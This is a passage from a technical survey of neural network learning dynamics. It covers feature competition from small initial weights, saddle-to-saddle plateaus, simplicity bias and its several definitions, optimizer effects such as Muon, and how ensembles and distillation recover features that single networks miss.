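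For one feature to exclude the other this strongly, the two must also have separate weights. If they instead feed a fully connected linear network with one output, the gradient of every hidden unit's input weights points in the same direction, with the two features in the ratio of their strengths. The network learns this one combination, and the shares end at 80% and 20% however small the initial weights are. Rawal and DeWeese found a similar result in nonlinear networks with one output, where several features of the target leave the initial plateau together. The target and the input data determine the proportions of these features in advance. The toy model therefore describes features that pass through different units or branches better than features that share them all.

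Networks that combine two types of input have such branches, and both outcomes occur in them. *On Uni-Modal Feature Learning in Supervised Multi-Modal Learning* (2023) constructs an example of exclusion with three useful features in each input. Two networks trained separately, one on each input, learn all six between them. A network trained on both inputs learns only three, because those already bring the training loss to zero. Adding a stronger feature that requires both inputs reduces the number to two. *Balancing Multi-modal Sensor Learning via Multi-objective Optimization* (2025) describes an example of ordering, in which training first approaches a solution that uses only one sensor and later adds the other. The sensor learned first isn't necessarily the one that lowers the loss more.

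### The neural race reduction

*The Neural Race Reduction* (Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen, 2022) introduced the phrase "neural race" and extended the linear theory to networks with gates, which switch units or connections on or off for each example. For any one example the network is linear, but different examples can use different pathways, so the whole network can compute nonlinear functions. No linear network can compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true, but a gated network with four pathways, one for each example, can. Its predicted loss curve closely matched those of ten ordinary networks of ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs) trained from small random weights.

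The gradient for any weight in such a network is a sum over all the pathways that run through it. Learning is therefore faster when a pathway's input correlates more strongly with its target output, and when more pathways share the same weight. The effect of correlation is familiar from linear networks. The number of pathways sharing a weight depends on the architecture, and it can favour one solution over another even when both fit the data equally well.

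Saxe and colleagues demonstrated this with a routing task, in which a network must carry information from any of M input groups to any of M output groups. The network could build a separate hidden pathway for each of the M² routes, or send them all through one shared representation. For weights of a given size, a pathway shared by P routes grows at a rate proportional to P in the middle layer and √P in the outer layers. With M = 10, a fully shared pathway therefore grows 100 times as fast as a separate one in the middle layer and 10 times as fast in the outer layers. All of these pathways reduce the same error, so the shared one removes most of it before the others have grown much.

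Only the shared solution works on routes that were absent from training. In the simulations, it won reliably once training included about 40% of the routes. Saxe and colleagues found a similar threshold with two standard image datasets, using rotations of the images as input groups and permutations of the outputs as output groups. Networks with large starting weights also fitted the training routes but failed on new ones, because they had enough random connections at the start to solve the task without building a shared representation.

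The reduction assumes squared error, weights that start small and already separated into modes, and correlation matrices that share the same underlying patterns. It also takes the gates as given, whereas an ordinary network has to learn when each unit is active. The claim about which pathway wins is inferred from the learning speeds of different gating schemes, each calculated separately. The main evidence for it is that networks trained from small random weights followed the curve predicted for the shared solution.

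### Plateaus and drops

A saddle is a point where the gradient is zero but the loss can still fall in some direction. In the toy model, the point where all weights are zero is a saddle when L is 2 or more. With L = 2 the loss surface curves downwards there, but with L = 3 the curvature is also zero, which is why the wait is so much longer.

When features have separate errors, training passes close to a series of saddles. After the network has learned the first feature, that feature's error is gone and the weights for the others are still tiny, so the gradient almost vanishes again. The loss plateaus until the next feature's weights have grown large enough to noticeably change the network's output, and then it drops. Researchers call this pattern saddle-to-saddle dynamics.

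*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) explains why the solutions at successive saddles become more complex. It measures complexity by the number of units a solution needs, where a unit is a hidden neuron, a convolutional filter or an attention head (the component that combines information from different positions in a transformer). A solution where a narrow network would stop learning is also a stationary point of a wider network, for instance when the extra unit's weights are zero. Some relations between weights also persist once they hold. For example, two units with identical weights receive identical gradients, so they stay identical and the network keeps behaving as if it had one fewer unit. Training from small initial weights moves close to such configurations, and each escape from a saddle typically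 adds one or a few effective units.

These results about stationary points and persistent relations apply to fully connected, convolutional and attention layers in networks of any depth. The analysis of how training moves between saddles covers only two-layer networks in which each unit's response is linear or quadratic in its input weights, including a simplified form of attention. Zhang and colleagues show that plateaus have different causes in the linear and quadratic cases.

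In the linear case, the network learns directions at different times because their strengths in the data differ. If weights start at size ε, then by the time those in the strongest direction (strength s₁) reach order 1, those in the next direction (strength s₂) have reached about ε^(1 − s₂/s₁). With ε = 0.0001, this is 0.01 if the second direction is half as strong as the first, but 0.4 if it is 90% as strong. Directions of similar strength therefore grow almost together. When all the strengths are equal, only the first plateau remains.

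In the quadratic case, the units separate because their starting weights differ. The simplest version is dv/dt = v². If one unit starts at 0.010 and another at 0.009, the first reaches 1 at time 99, when the second is still at 0.083, so a lead of 11% has become twelvefold. Equal strengths in the data shorten these plateaus without removing them. Adding more attention heads has the same effect because it narrows the gaps between starting values. In linear networks, extra width has little effect.

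Two-layer networks with tanh units also start by strengthening one direction, but their nonlinearity then keeps them from acting like a one-unit network, and they probably skip the saddles. Networks with large random starting weights generally skip them too.

### Alternating gradient flows

*Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) turned this picture into an algorithm that predicts the timing and size of each drop in the loss. It treats every neuron in a two-layer network as either dormant, with weights near zero, or active. While the loss is on a plateau, each dormant neuron turns towards the direction that maximizes its utility, the average product of its output and the remaining error. Dormant neurons are too small to affect the error, so they do this independently. Each one grows at a rate set by its utility, and the first to cross its threshold becomes active.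 The threshold depends on the neuron's starting size through the same logarithm or power as in the toy model. The active neurons then adjust together until they can lower the loss no further, and the process repeats with the error that remains.

Active neurons can also become dormant again during this adjustment, so the network can lose a feature it learned early. Kunin and colleagues applied the algorithm to four kinds of two-layer network.

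| Network | What it learns, in order | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Diagonal linear, with separate weights for each input | Individual inputs | Proof that the algorithm matches gradient flow as the starting size goes to zero |
| Fully connected linear | Modes, one at a time | Conjecture that agrees with simulations |
| Transformer with linear attention only, fitting a regression to examples in its input | Directions in which the inputs vary, largest variance first | Agreement with an earlier analysis and with simulations |
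| Quadratic units, adding numbers and keeping the remainder | Wave frequencies, largest amplitude first | Derivation with simplifying assumptions, and simulations |

In the addition task, a nonlinear network learns features one after another. Each number is represented by a fixed pattern shifted around a circle. In one simulation, the pattern consisted of three waves with amplitudes of 10, 5 and 2.5, and the network learned them in that order. Removing the error for one frequency leaves the problem for the others unchanged, so learning one doesn't prevent the network from learning another. The algorithm's lower bound on the wait for a frequency is inversely proportional to the cube of its amplitude, so halving the amplitude multiplies the bound by eight, other things being equal.

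In the attention-only transformer, the two kinds of separation occur together. The data determine which direction the network learns next, while the starting weights help determine which attention head learns it. Two networks trained from different seeds can therefore learn the same features in the same order but in different heads.

It is less certain how much of this carries over to practical training. When Kunin and colleagues trained a two-layer ReLU network on photographs from extremely small initial weights, the loss fell smoothly rather than in steps. They suggest that many neurons may have become active so soon after one another that the drops in loss merged, but also that the algorithm may not apply there. For deeper networks, *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (Kumar and Haupt, 2025) proves that near a saddle where some neurons have zero weights, small weights stay small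 for a long time while settling into a direction. In the paper's experiments, training then moved on to another saddle of the same type. Kumar and Haupt say it is an open problem to prove that deep networks follow this pattern throughout training.

### Ordinary starting sizes

Most of these results assume far smaller starting weights than practitioners normally use. Zhang and colleagues found that the plateaus gradually shorten as the starting weights get larger. At intermediate sizes, the networks still learned solutions of roughly increasing complexity, although the steps in the loss were less distinct.

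Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Orthogonal Multi-Index Models Beyond Small Initialization*, proved that learning in stages also occurs at the standard starting size, but for a different reason. Their target is a sum of identical functions, each depending on the input along a different direction, with all the directions at right angles. At the standard size, the network's initial output is already large enough to affect the error, so neurons affect one another's growth from the beginning.

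The network first fits the target's average value, which fixes the total mass of the weights (their average squared size). After that, useful weights can grow only if others shrink. Mass moves from irrelevant input directions to relevant ones, and then from neurons spread across the relevant directions to neurons aligned with a single target direction. The loss drops at each stage. Training with ordinary gradient descent followed the same sequence in an experiment with 100 input dimensions, 20 relevant directions and 250 neurons.

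Zhou and colleagues summarize the competition with two equations, in which p is useful mass and q is competing mass:

dp/dt = p · (−λ + A(1 − p − Bq) + κ(1 − p))

dq/dt = q · (−λ + A(1 − p − Bq))

A, B and κ are positive constants, and λ is the strength of weight decay, which continually shrinks all weights. The terms in A hold the total roughly constant. Only p gets the extra term κ(1 − p), so q/p falls at that relative rate. This advantage fades as p approaches 1, and without weight decay q eventually shrinks only as 1/t. Weight decay keeps p slightly below 1, which preserves some of the advantage and makes q shrink exponentially. With A = 10, κ = 1 and λ = 0.1, p settles at 0.991 and q/p eventually falls by about 0.9% per unit of time.

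Chance affects which neurons come to represent each direction, because the successful ones are among those best aligned with it early on. With enough neurons, though, some are well aligned with each target direction, and the proof shows that the network learns every target direction with high probability. The target depends on all these directions, so the competition removes irrelevant and poorly aligned weights without excluding any useful feature. The proof also requires normally distributed inputs, a two-layer network and a slightly modified form of gradient flow.

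## Simplicity bias: when an easier feature wins over a more predictive one

When features compete from small starting weights, the stronger one usually wins. A feature's strength depends on its availability as well as its predictivity, so a more available feature can win over a more predictive one. Researchers call this simplicity bias, the tendency of trained networks to rely on simpler features even when more complex ones predict the target as well or better. "Simple" has several technical meanings, and a feature can be simple in one sense but complex in another.

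### Five meanings of "simple"

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a decision boundary needs to reach the best accuracy the feature allows. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (Chang, Wang and Sun, 2025) measures a network's simplicity by frequency, so a network is simpler if its output responds more to gradual changes across an image than to fine detail. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) defines the bias as relying on only a few directions in the input space when the remaining directions would also predict the label.

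Another approach measures description length. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) uses Lempel-Ziv complexity, which is low when a function's list of outputs is repetitive and so compresses well. Hermann and Lampinen instead measured how accurately a linear decoder could recover a feature from an untrained network.

Two rules for strings of 15 binary digits show how these measures can disagree. A string satisfies the majority rule if most of its digits are ones, and the parity rule if the number of ones is odd.

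| Measure | Majority | Parity |
|---|---|---|
| Boundaries crossed as the number of ones goes from 0 to 15 | 1 | 15 |
| Chance that flipping one random digit changes the answer | 21% | 100% |
| Input directions needed | 1 (the number of ones) | 1 (the number of ones) |
| Description | "more than seven ones" | "an odd number of ones" |
| Linear decoder fitted to the digits | Perfect | Chance |

The second row is the equivalent of frequency for binary inputs. The rules are equal in dimension and about equally simple to describe, but parity is far more complex by the other three measures. *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions* (2018) notes the same asymmetry. A function that barely reacts to changes in its input is also simple by the other measures the paper considers, but random networks may still rarely compute a function that is simple by those measures.

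### Slabs and joined images

Shah and colleagues built inputs with 50 features, each of which predicted the label perfectly. One feature was linear, with values between 0.1 and 1 for one class and between −1 and −0.1 for the other. The other 49 were slab features, whose values fell into five intervals that alternated between the two classes, so each needed a boundary with four pieces. A random rotation then mixed all the features across the input coordinates.

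Randomizing the linear feature in the test examples reduced the networks' accuracy to chance. Randomizing all 49 slab features at once changed neither their accuracy nor their confidence. Fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks all behaved this way, and a wide network did so even with 249 slab features. When Shah and colleagues removed the linear feature, networks trained on the same number of examples reached 100% accuracy using the slabs, so neither limited capacity nor a shortage of data explains why the networks ignored the slabs when the linear feature was present.

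They repeated the experiment with images that joined a handwritten digit from MNIST to a photograph from CIFAR-10. One class paired a zero with a car, and the other paired a one with a truck. Four standard convolutional architectures reached 100% accuracy, fell to chance when the digits were randomized, and kept their accuracy when the photographs were randomized. A network trained on the photographs alone reached only 95.4%, so the photographs were a slightly worse predictor in practice.

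In a third experiment, Shah and colleagues removed that complication by making the simple feature the worse predictor. In 10% of examples, they drew the linear feature from a range where it carried no information, so a rule using only that feature could be right at most 95% of the time. Each slab feature, now with seven intervals, still predicted the label perfectly. The networks scored 94% to 95% on new examples, and about 50% when the linear feature was random. Tuning the learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay did not improve these results.

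Training accuracy was between 98.4% and 99.9%, higher than the linear feature alone allows, so the networks must have memorized most of the exceptions. This fits the earlier finding that memorization can remove the error that would otherwise push a network towards the more predictive feature.

Networks can still learn the neglected half of the joined images, however. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports finding networks that use the photographs. Its method treats the top-ranked components of a network's spectrum as the network's most important features.

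### Trading predictivity for availability

Hermann and Lampinen tested how predictive an easy feature must be before a network relies on it over a more predictive but harder one. Their inputs were strings of 32 binary digits. A single linear layer could extract the easy feature, while the hard one required an XOR computation. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time, and they varied the easy feature's predictivity from 50% to 100%. Five-layer networks relied on the hard feature when the easy one was a weak predictor, but they relied mainly on the easy one by the time its predictivity had reached 80%.

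In their image experiments, colour was the easiest feature to decode from untrained networks, followed by shape and then texture, and trained networks favoured the features in the same order. When colour and shape both predicted the label perfectly, shape was harder to decode from some layers after training than before.

Easy features also led to more consistent representations. To compare two networks, Hermann and Lampinen measured how differently each network responded to the two images in every pair, then correlated the two sets of differences. The average correlation was 0.62 between networks trained to recognize shape, but 0.41 between those trained to recognize texture. Two untrained networks had a correlation of 0.62, so training on texture made networks less alike than they were before training. These correlations don't show which feature a network adopts, since a hard feature could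 win in every run and still be represented differently each time.

Hermann and colleagues varied predictivity and availability separately. They embedded two noisy features, a core feature and a shortcut, in a 100-dimensional input and kept the core feature's predictivity at 0.9. The shortcut was never more predictive than the core feature, but they sometimes made it many times larger.

When two features were equally predictive, networks relied on the larger one more than an optimal classifier would. If the difference in size was great enough, they relied more on the larger feature even when it was the worse predictor, for instance when it was 64 times as large and right 85% of the time. The bias was stronger in deeper networks. It was also clearly stronger in networks with ReLU or tanh units than in linear networks, which stayed close to the optimal classifier.

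They found a similar pattern in photographs of birds. As they made the background more predictive, its influence on the network grew faster than it would in an optimal classifier. Enlarging the bird, deleting patches of background or removing the background's colour each improved accuracy on pictures where the background didn't match the type of bird.

### Theories of why the easier feature wins

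In the case that Shah and colleagues analysed mathematically, the linear feature is +1 for one class and −1 for the other. The competing slab feature is 0 for one class and either −1 or +1 for the other. The linear feature's average product with the label is 1. The slab feature's is zero because its −1 and +1 values cancel, so it has no strength by the definition used so far.

A network with one hidden layer can use the slab feature, but early in training the gradient barely changes the weights on that feature. Shah and colleagues proved that after a fixed number of training steps, the weights on the linear feature are roughly √d times as large as those on the slab feature, where d is the number of inputs. This holds with high probability over the random initial weights, so the linear feature wins for almost every seed.

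Morwani and colleagues studied the end of training instead. Their theorem covers very wide networks with one hidden layer, trained on features that are independent of one another within each class. One feature separates the classes linearly, with a single threshold, and the others need nonlinear boundaries. If training converges and some technical conditions hold, the network approaches a maximum-margin solution with just two kinds of hidden unit, both responding only to the linear feature. Adding more nonlinear features does not change this. But the theorem requires the linear feature to separate the classes by a wide margin, so that feature has an advantage in size as well as simplicity.

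They tested this on photographs, using a pretrained network to turn each image into 2,048 numbers and training a classifier with 100 hidden units on top. For a two-class dataset, they found a single direction that nearly determined the classifier's output. Its accuracy was 93%, and it fell only to 90% when they replaced everything except that direction with another image's values. Scored against the labels of the images that had supplied those values, the classifier was right only half the time. The dependence on one direction counts as a bias because a second classifier, trained with that direction removed, was still highly accurate. The dependence alone would not show a bias, since any linear classifier with two classes depends on a single direction.

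Lim and colleagues describe shortcuts as leading eigenfunctions of a kernel. In a very wide network, the kernel measures how much a training step on one input changes the output for another. An eigenfunction is a pattern of outputs that the network learns at a single rate. With squared error, the error in that pattern shrinks over training time t as exp(−ηλt), where η is the learning rate and λ is the pattern's eigenvalue. The network therefore learns patterns with large eigenvalues first.

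For a linear network and the clustered data described earlier, the eigenvalue for a cluster's direction is

λ = v + π

where v is again the variance within clusters and π the cluster's share of the data. With v = 0.1, a cluster with 45% of the data has an eigenvalue of 0.55 and one with 5% has 0.15, so the error for the larger cluster shrinks almost four times as fast.

Lim and colleagues also used the kernel to measure availability in real images, defined as how closely a labelling aligns with the leading eigenfunctions. On two standard datasets, labels based on a shortcut scored higher than the true labels. Because they had identified these shortcuts by inspecting the networks' predictions, the result is better evidence that the method can explain known shortcuts than that it can predict new ones.

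### Are linear networks exempt?

Hermann and colleagues used the same kind of kernel to explain why their linear networks were nearly unbiased. Let a be the size of a feature and μ the distance of each class average from zero, in standard deviations. The value of μ determines predictivity: 1.28 corresponds to 0.9, and 1.04 to 0.85. They proved that in a linear network, changing a does not make the network more sensitive to one feature than the other. A ReLU network is more sensitive to feature 1 when

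a₁μ₁ > a₂μ₂

The product aμ is the feature's strength, the kind of combined measure that Hermann and colleagues criticized. By this criterion, a shortcut with a predictivity of 0.85 beats a core feature with 0.9 once the shortcut is 1.24 times as large. However, the theorem gives only the direction of the bias. The difference in sensitivity first appears in the ninth derivative, so it may be very small when the features are similar in size.

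Other results show that linear models can favour shortcuts. In the toy model with L = 1, doubling one feature's strength cut the other's share of the output to a fifth. The two features are interchangeable, so many combinations of them fit the data, and the features' sizes affect which combination training reaches. In Hermann and colleagues' data, each feature has its own noise, so there is one best linear rule. Making a feature larger only changes the weight needed to express that rule.

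Size can still matter before a linear model reaches the best rule. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) studies a linear model with a core feature of size β_c that always matches the label, and a shortcut of size β_s that matches it with probability α. The shortcut dominates when it has the greater strength:

β_s(2α − 1) > β_c

A shortcut twice as large as the core feature therefore dominates only if it predicts the correct label more than 75% of the time. In simulations, learning on examples with a misleading shortcut changed at the point the formula predicted.

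Lim and colleagues also object that the theorem about linear networks assumes examples vary little within each class. This assumption removes the effect they found, in which larger clusters keep more influence even after training. A linear network is therefore unbiased with respect to size only under certain conditions. Nonlinearity adds to the bias but is not its only source.

### More data can change the winner

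If an easy feature wins because the hard one takes longer to learn, more training data might reverse the result. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, turned this idea into a quantitative prediction. They treat learning as an attempt to describe the training labels in as few bits as possible. The total cost of relying on a given feature is

cost = L + N · h

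where L is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, N is the number of training examples, and h is the average number of bits needed to correct the rule's prediction for each label. With little data, L dominates and the simplest rule is cheapest. As N grows, the more accurate rule eventually repays its longer description.

Suppose colour predicts the label 80% of the time and shape 95%. Correcting the errors takes 0.72 bits per label with colour and 0.29 with shape, so shape saves 0.44 bits on each example. If the shape rule takes 1,000 more bits to describe, shape gives the shorter total description after about 2,300 examples. If colour is right only 70% of the time, this happens after about 1,700.

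To estimate L, Marty and colleagues trained networks on growing amounts of data in which only one feature was informative. They added up the extra loss on new examples before the network had fully learned the rule. By this measure, a rule is simple if the network learns it from few examples, which is closer to availability than to the everyday idea of simplicity. Parity, for example, can be described briefly in words but could have a very long description by this measure.

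They tested the account on handwritten digits with two added features. Colour was a simple but unreliable predictor. A watermark, drawn from a bank of random patterns, was highly predictive but required the network to memorize the patterns. In one set of experiments, networks switched from colour to digit shape as the training set grew. In another, they switched from shape to the watermark, and a larger bank of patterns delayed the switch. Across all configurations, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976.

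This test also used networks to measure the costs, so it does not show that networks follow an independent standard of simplicity. But the costs were measured by learning each feature separately, and they still predicted which feature would win when several were present. The predicted switch between features is abrupt, whereas real networks switched gradually, probably because they can use parts of both features. Marty and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not yet cover rules that combine several partly predictive features.

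This account may explain why the noisy linear feature persisted in Shah and colleagues' experiment. That feature was uninformative in 10% of examples, so ignoring the slabs added only about 0.1 bits per label. If N₀ examples are enough to learn the slabs alone, encoding the slab rule takes at most about N₀ bits, because guessing a binary label takes one bit. The switch might therefore need up to 10N₀ examples, so a dataset large enough to learn a feature alone may be too small for that feature to win. Hermann and Lampinen's networks had only 256 training examples, so their crossover might also move with more data.

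### Data, architecture or optimizer?

Data cannot be the only source of simplicity bias, because networks have a version of it before training. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney and Hartmann (2024) examined the functions computed by networks with random weights. Networks built from common components, such as ReLU units, residual connections and layer normalization, mostly computed simple functions. Other components could be used to build networks biased towards any level of complexity. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* reviews evidence that random ReLU networks exponentially favour functions with low Lempel-Ziv complexity.

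Some of this preference remains without gradient descent. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) summarizes work in which researchers drew random weights until a network fit the training data, and the resulting networks still did well on new examples. This suggests that at least part of the bias comes from the architecture, though the optimizer may still affect which of two features wins.

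*To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) shows that it can. Some developers of large language models have adopted the Muon optimizer for its speed. Ordinary gradient descent changes a weight matrix most in the directions where the gradient is largest. Muon instead decomposes the update into its singular directions and gives them all roughly the same size.

In a two-layer linear network with small starting weights, gradient descent takes time proportional to 1/s to learn a component of strength s. A simplified version of Muon instead makes every component grow at the same rate. Both layers grow linearly with time t, so their product grows as t², and a component reaches its target strength s after a time proportional to √s. If two components have strengths 4 and 1, gradient descent takes four times as long to learn the weak one as the strong one, while the simplified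 Muon learns the weak one in half the time it needs for the strong one. It also avoids the saddles that make gradient descent learn components one by one.

Dragutinović and colleagues trained convolutional networks on handwritten digits with an added bright pixel, whose position also indicated the digit. When the pixel's position indicated a different digit from the one shown, networks trained with stochastic gradient descent more often predicted the digit shown, while those trained with Muon more often predicted the digit indicated by the pixel. The data and architecture were the same, so the difference came from the optimizer.

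A single pixel is a simpler cue than a handwritten digit by most of the measures above, yet gradient descent favoured the digit because the pixel's small size made it a weak cue. When Dragutinović and colleagues made the pixel brighter, Muon overtook gradient descent in accuracy on digits without the pixel. They compared the optimizers at the point when each performed best on such digits, which a practitioner unaware of the shortcut could not identify. Even so, the reversal shows that neither optimizer is generally safer against shortcuts.

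Simplicity bias therefore depends on the data, the architecture and the optimizer. The optimizer determines how much a difference in feature strength affects the order in which the network learns the features.

### When the bias helps and when it hurts

Learning strong components first can help a network find structure that different parts of a task share. Dragutinović and colleagues used a version of the routing task from the previous section, with seven input groups and seven output groups, and trained on 14 of the 49 possible routes. Gradient descent found a shared solution that also worked on the other 35. The simplified Muon fitted the training routes equally well but failed on the rest.

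They found a similar difference in a small transformer that learned to count around a cycle of eight numbers in steps of different sizes. After training on steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3, the network trained with gradient descent could also count in steps of −2, but the one trained with Muon was poor at this. These tasks are tiny, and it is uncertain whether the difference matters in large language models, which researchers do not yet know how to train stably with plain gradient descent.

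Simplicity bias is most clearly harmful when the simple feature is fragile. In Shah and colleagues' slab data, the margin of a classifier that used all d features would grow as √d, so changing its answer would take a much larger disturbance than it would for a classifier that used one feature. Their networks did not gain this protection. A small disturbance, the same for every image, defeated a network trained on the joined images, and 99.3% of it fell on the digit half. The networks could also remain highly confident when every complex feature contradicted the simple one.

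Chang and colleagues studied the trade-off in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Replacing the ReLU units in one version with smoother ones raised its ratio of low-frequency to high-frequency sensitivity from 1.59 to 2.42, which they interpret as a stronger simplicity bias. Models with a stronger bias did better on images from new sources after further training, but they were less robust to image changes designed to fool them.

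The result for new sources does not necessarily contradict Shah and colleagues, who blame simplicity bias for failures outside the training distribution, because the two groups define simplicity differently and test different changes. Shah and colleagues randomized the simple feature, so a network that relied on it was bound to fail. But if a new camera or location mainly alters fine detail, a network that relies on coarse patterns should do better. Marty and colleagues' experiments include both situations, with more data helping when it moved networks from colour to digit shape and hurting when it moved them from shape to the watermark.

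When simplicity bias does harm, training several networks from different seeds may not help. Shah and colleagues combined independently trained networks, and the combination still ignored every complex feature. Morwani and colleagues trained two classifiers independently on the same pretrained features of their two-class photographs, and the less accurate classifier made about 96% of the errors that the more accurate one made. This overlap fell to 79% when they removed the first classifier's main input direction before training the second. Averaging the outputs of this second pair also gave better resistance to random noise than averaging those of two independently trained classifiers.

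## Exact ties: how training picks one of two equivalent features

When two features have the same strength, neither has an advantage in the competition described so far. Training may still end with one of them supplying nearly all of the output, which is an example of symmetry breaking.

If swapping the two features changes neither the loss nor the learning rule, and any pair of starting weights is as likely as the same pair swapped, then any pair of final weights is also as likely as the same pair swapped. For example, if 40% of seeds end with weights near (1, 0), another 40% must end near (0, 1). An individual run can break the symmetry by favoring one feature, but the distribution of final weights over seeds stays symmetric.

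Averages over seeds hide this, as they did for the language models described earlier, but counting how often each feature wins can show whether the tie is real. If every run has a clear winner, tied features would split 18 to 2 or worse in only about one in 2,500 sets of 20 runs, so such a split suggests that one feature had an advantage.

### A ridge and a bowl

Whether single runs end unequal depends on whether training shrinks or amplifies a small initial difference. Either can happen on a perfectly symmetric surface. A ball placed slightly off the centre of a bowl rolls back to the middle, but one placed slightly off the top of a ridge rolls further down the side it started on.

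If a loss has a single minimum, swapping the two equivalent features must leave that minimum unchanged, so the features have equal weights there, whatever the random seed. *Quantifying the failure of symmetry learning in linear diffusion models* (2026) describes a similar case in generative models that learn to remove noise from data. When the data are fully symmetric and samples are effectively unlimited, the random starting weights are the only source of asymmetry. The model's departure from symmetry stays large until it has learned the symmetric structure, and then nearly vanishes.

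### Equal strengths in the toy model

In the toy model with both strengths equal to 1, each feature follows

du/dt = L · u^(L−1) · (1 − f)

Dividing by u gives the relative growth rate, L · u^(L−2) · (1 − f). Since the error is shared, any difference in relative growth comes from the factor u^(L−2). With L = 1 the larger weight grows more slowly in relative terms, with L = 2 both grow at the same relative rate, and with L of 3 or more the larger one grows faster. In each case, some quantity stays constant throughout training:

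| Multiplicative depth | What stays constant |
|---|---|
| L = 1 | u₁ − u₂ |
| L = 2 | u₁ / u₂ |
| L ≥ 3 | 1/u₂^(L−2) − 1/u₁^(L−2) |

With L = 1 and both weights starting at zero, the difference stays zero and each feature ends with half of the output. A small initial difference persists, but it becomes insignificant as both weights grow. With L = 2, the ratio of the two weights stays constant. With L = 3, the gap between 1/u₂ and 1/u₁ stays constant. That gap is large when both weights start small, so u₂ must still be small when u₁ has grown to about 1.

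The next table gives feature 2's final share of the output when feature 1 starts 10% ahead.

| Starting values of u₁ and u₂ | L = 1 | L = 2 | L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11 and 0.10 | 49.5% | 45.2% | 13.3% |
| 0.011 and 0.010 | 49.95% | 45.2% | 0.1% |
| 0.0011 and 0.0010 | 49.995% | 45.2% | 0.0001% |

In this model, a tie therefore produces winner-take-all only if the multiplicative depth L is at least 3 and the starting weights are small. With L = 2, the final shares can still be very unequal, but only if the starting weights were. When the starting weights are the absolute values of independent draws from a normal distribution, one feature ends with over 90% of the output in 41% of seeds with L = 2, regardless of the starting size. With L = 3 and a typical starting size of 0.01, this happens in more than 99% of seeds.

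### Two views of every class

The best-known theorem about such ties came from a puzzle about ensembles, which average the outputs of several networks. In *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) trained ten networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, changing only the random seed. With one architecture, the networks averaged 76.4% accuracy on test images, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, but their ensemble reached 81.1%. Since averaging helped, the networks must have made different mistakes, even though they were about equally accurate.

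Allen-Zhu and Li's explanation is that images contain several "views" of their class, any one of which is enough to classify the image. A network can recognize a car by its headlights, wheels or windows, but a photograph from the front may not show the wheels. In their simplest example, class 1 has views v₁ and v₂, and class 2 has v₃ and v₄. Both views of the correct class appear in 80% of images, only the first in 10%, and only the second in the other 10%. Every image also contains one view from the wrong class at a tenth of the normal strength.

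Suppose a network learns v₁ first. It then correctly classifies the 90% of class 1 images that contain v₁, either alone or with v₂. Once their margins are large, these images contribute almost nothing to the gradient. The network could still learn v₂ from the images with v₂ alone, but these are few, so it memorizes them from their random noise instead. It reaches 100% accuracy on the training set but only 90% on new images, because it fails on those that contain only v₂. This is gradient starvation followed by memorization, as in the earlier sections, but here v₁ has no advantage over v₂.

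The theorem covers k classes, with k large, and two views per class. Each input consists of k² patches, a few of which contain views while the rest are mostly noise. A share μ of the inputs are single-view, meaning that one view of the correct class is strong and the other very weak. The network applies the same neurons to every patch and sums their responses to get a score for each class. Each neuron's response to an input of size z is a smoothed ReLU:

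- 0 if z is negative
- z^q / (q·ϱ^(q−1)) if z is between 0 and a small threshold ϱ
- z − (1 − 1/q)·ϱ if z is above the threshold

The power q is 4 in the main version, and the proof works for any whole number from 3 upwards. At small z, the slope of the response is proportional to z^(q−1), so a neuron that starts with a small weight u on some view strengthens that weight at a rate proportional to u^(q−1). This is the toy model's equation with L = q. The network has only one trainable layer, but its curved activation amplifies small leads as multiplying more weights together would.

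The outcome for each view depends on the neuron whose random starting weights match that view best. When the two views of a class are equally strong, the view with the better initial match wins, and by symmetry each view has a one-half probability of winning. The proof requires the winner to lead by at least a small margin, but the proportion of classes where the two initial matches are too close shrinks towards zero as k grows. The theorem also allows views of unequal strength, which the next section covers.

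With high probability, the trained network fits every training example and has a test error between 0.49μ and 0.51μ. The error doesn't depend on which view of each class the network learned, because about half of the class's single-view images show only the view it missed, whichever one that is. The learned views differ from seed to seed, but with 100 classes, all 2¹⁰⁰ possible sets of them give practically the same test accuracy.

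### Why ensembles and distillation recover the missing view

In an ensemble, some networks have learned v₁ and others v₂. On an image that contains only v₂, the networks that learned v₂ give the correct class a high score, which outweighs the low scores the other networks give to wrong classes. If each network learns one of the two views independently and with equal probability, the chance that ten networks all miss a given view is 1 in 1,024. Allen-Zhu and Li proved that an ensemble's error falls to at most 0.001μ, and that the number of networks needed grows only slowly with the number of classes.

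They also explain why a single network can acquire the ensemble's knowledge through distillation, in which it learns to match the ensemble's outputs as well as the labels. Consider an image of class 1 that contains both of that class's views and a faint trace of v₄. The ensemble has learned all four views, so it scores class 1 and class 2 in the ratio 2 to 0.1. A network that has learned v₃ but not v₄ gives class 2 a score of zero. Training on labels alone doesn't correct this, because the network already classifies the image correctly. Distillation restores a training error, the gap between the network's score and the ensemble's, which the network can remove only by learning v₄. The distilled network's test error is also at most 0.001μ.

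Self-distillation, where the teacher is a single network with the same architecture, has a smaller effect. Two independently trained networks both miss a given view with probability one quarter. If one then learns to match the other, it keeps its own views and gains the other's, and the theorem limits its error to 0.26μ.

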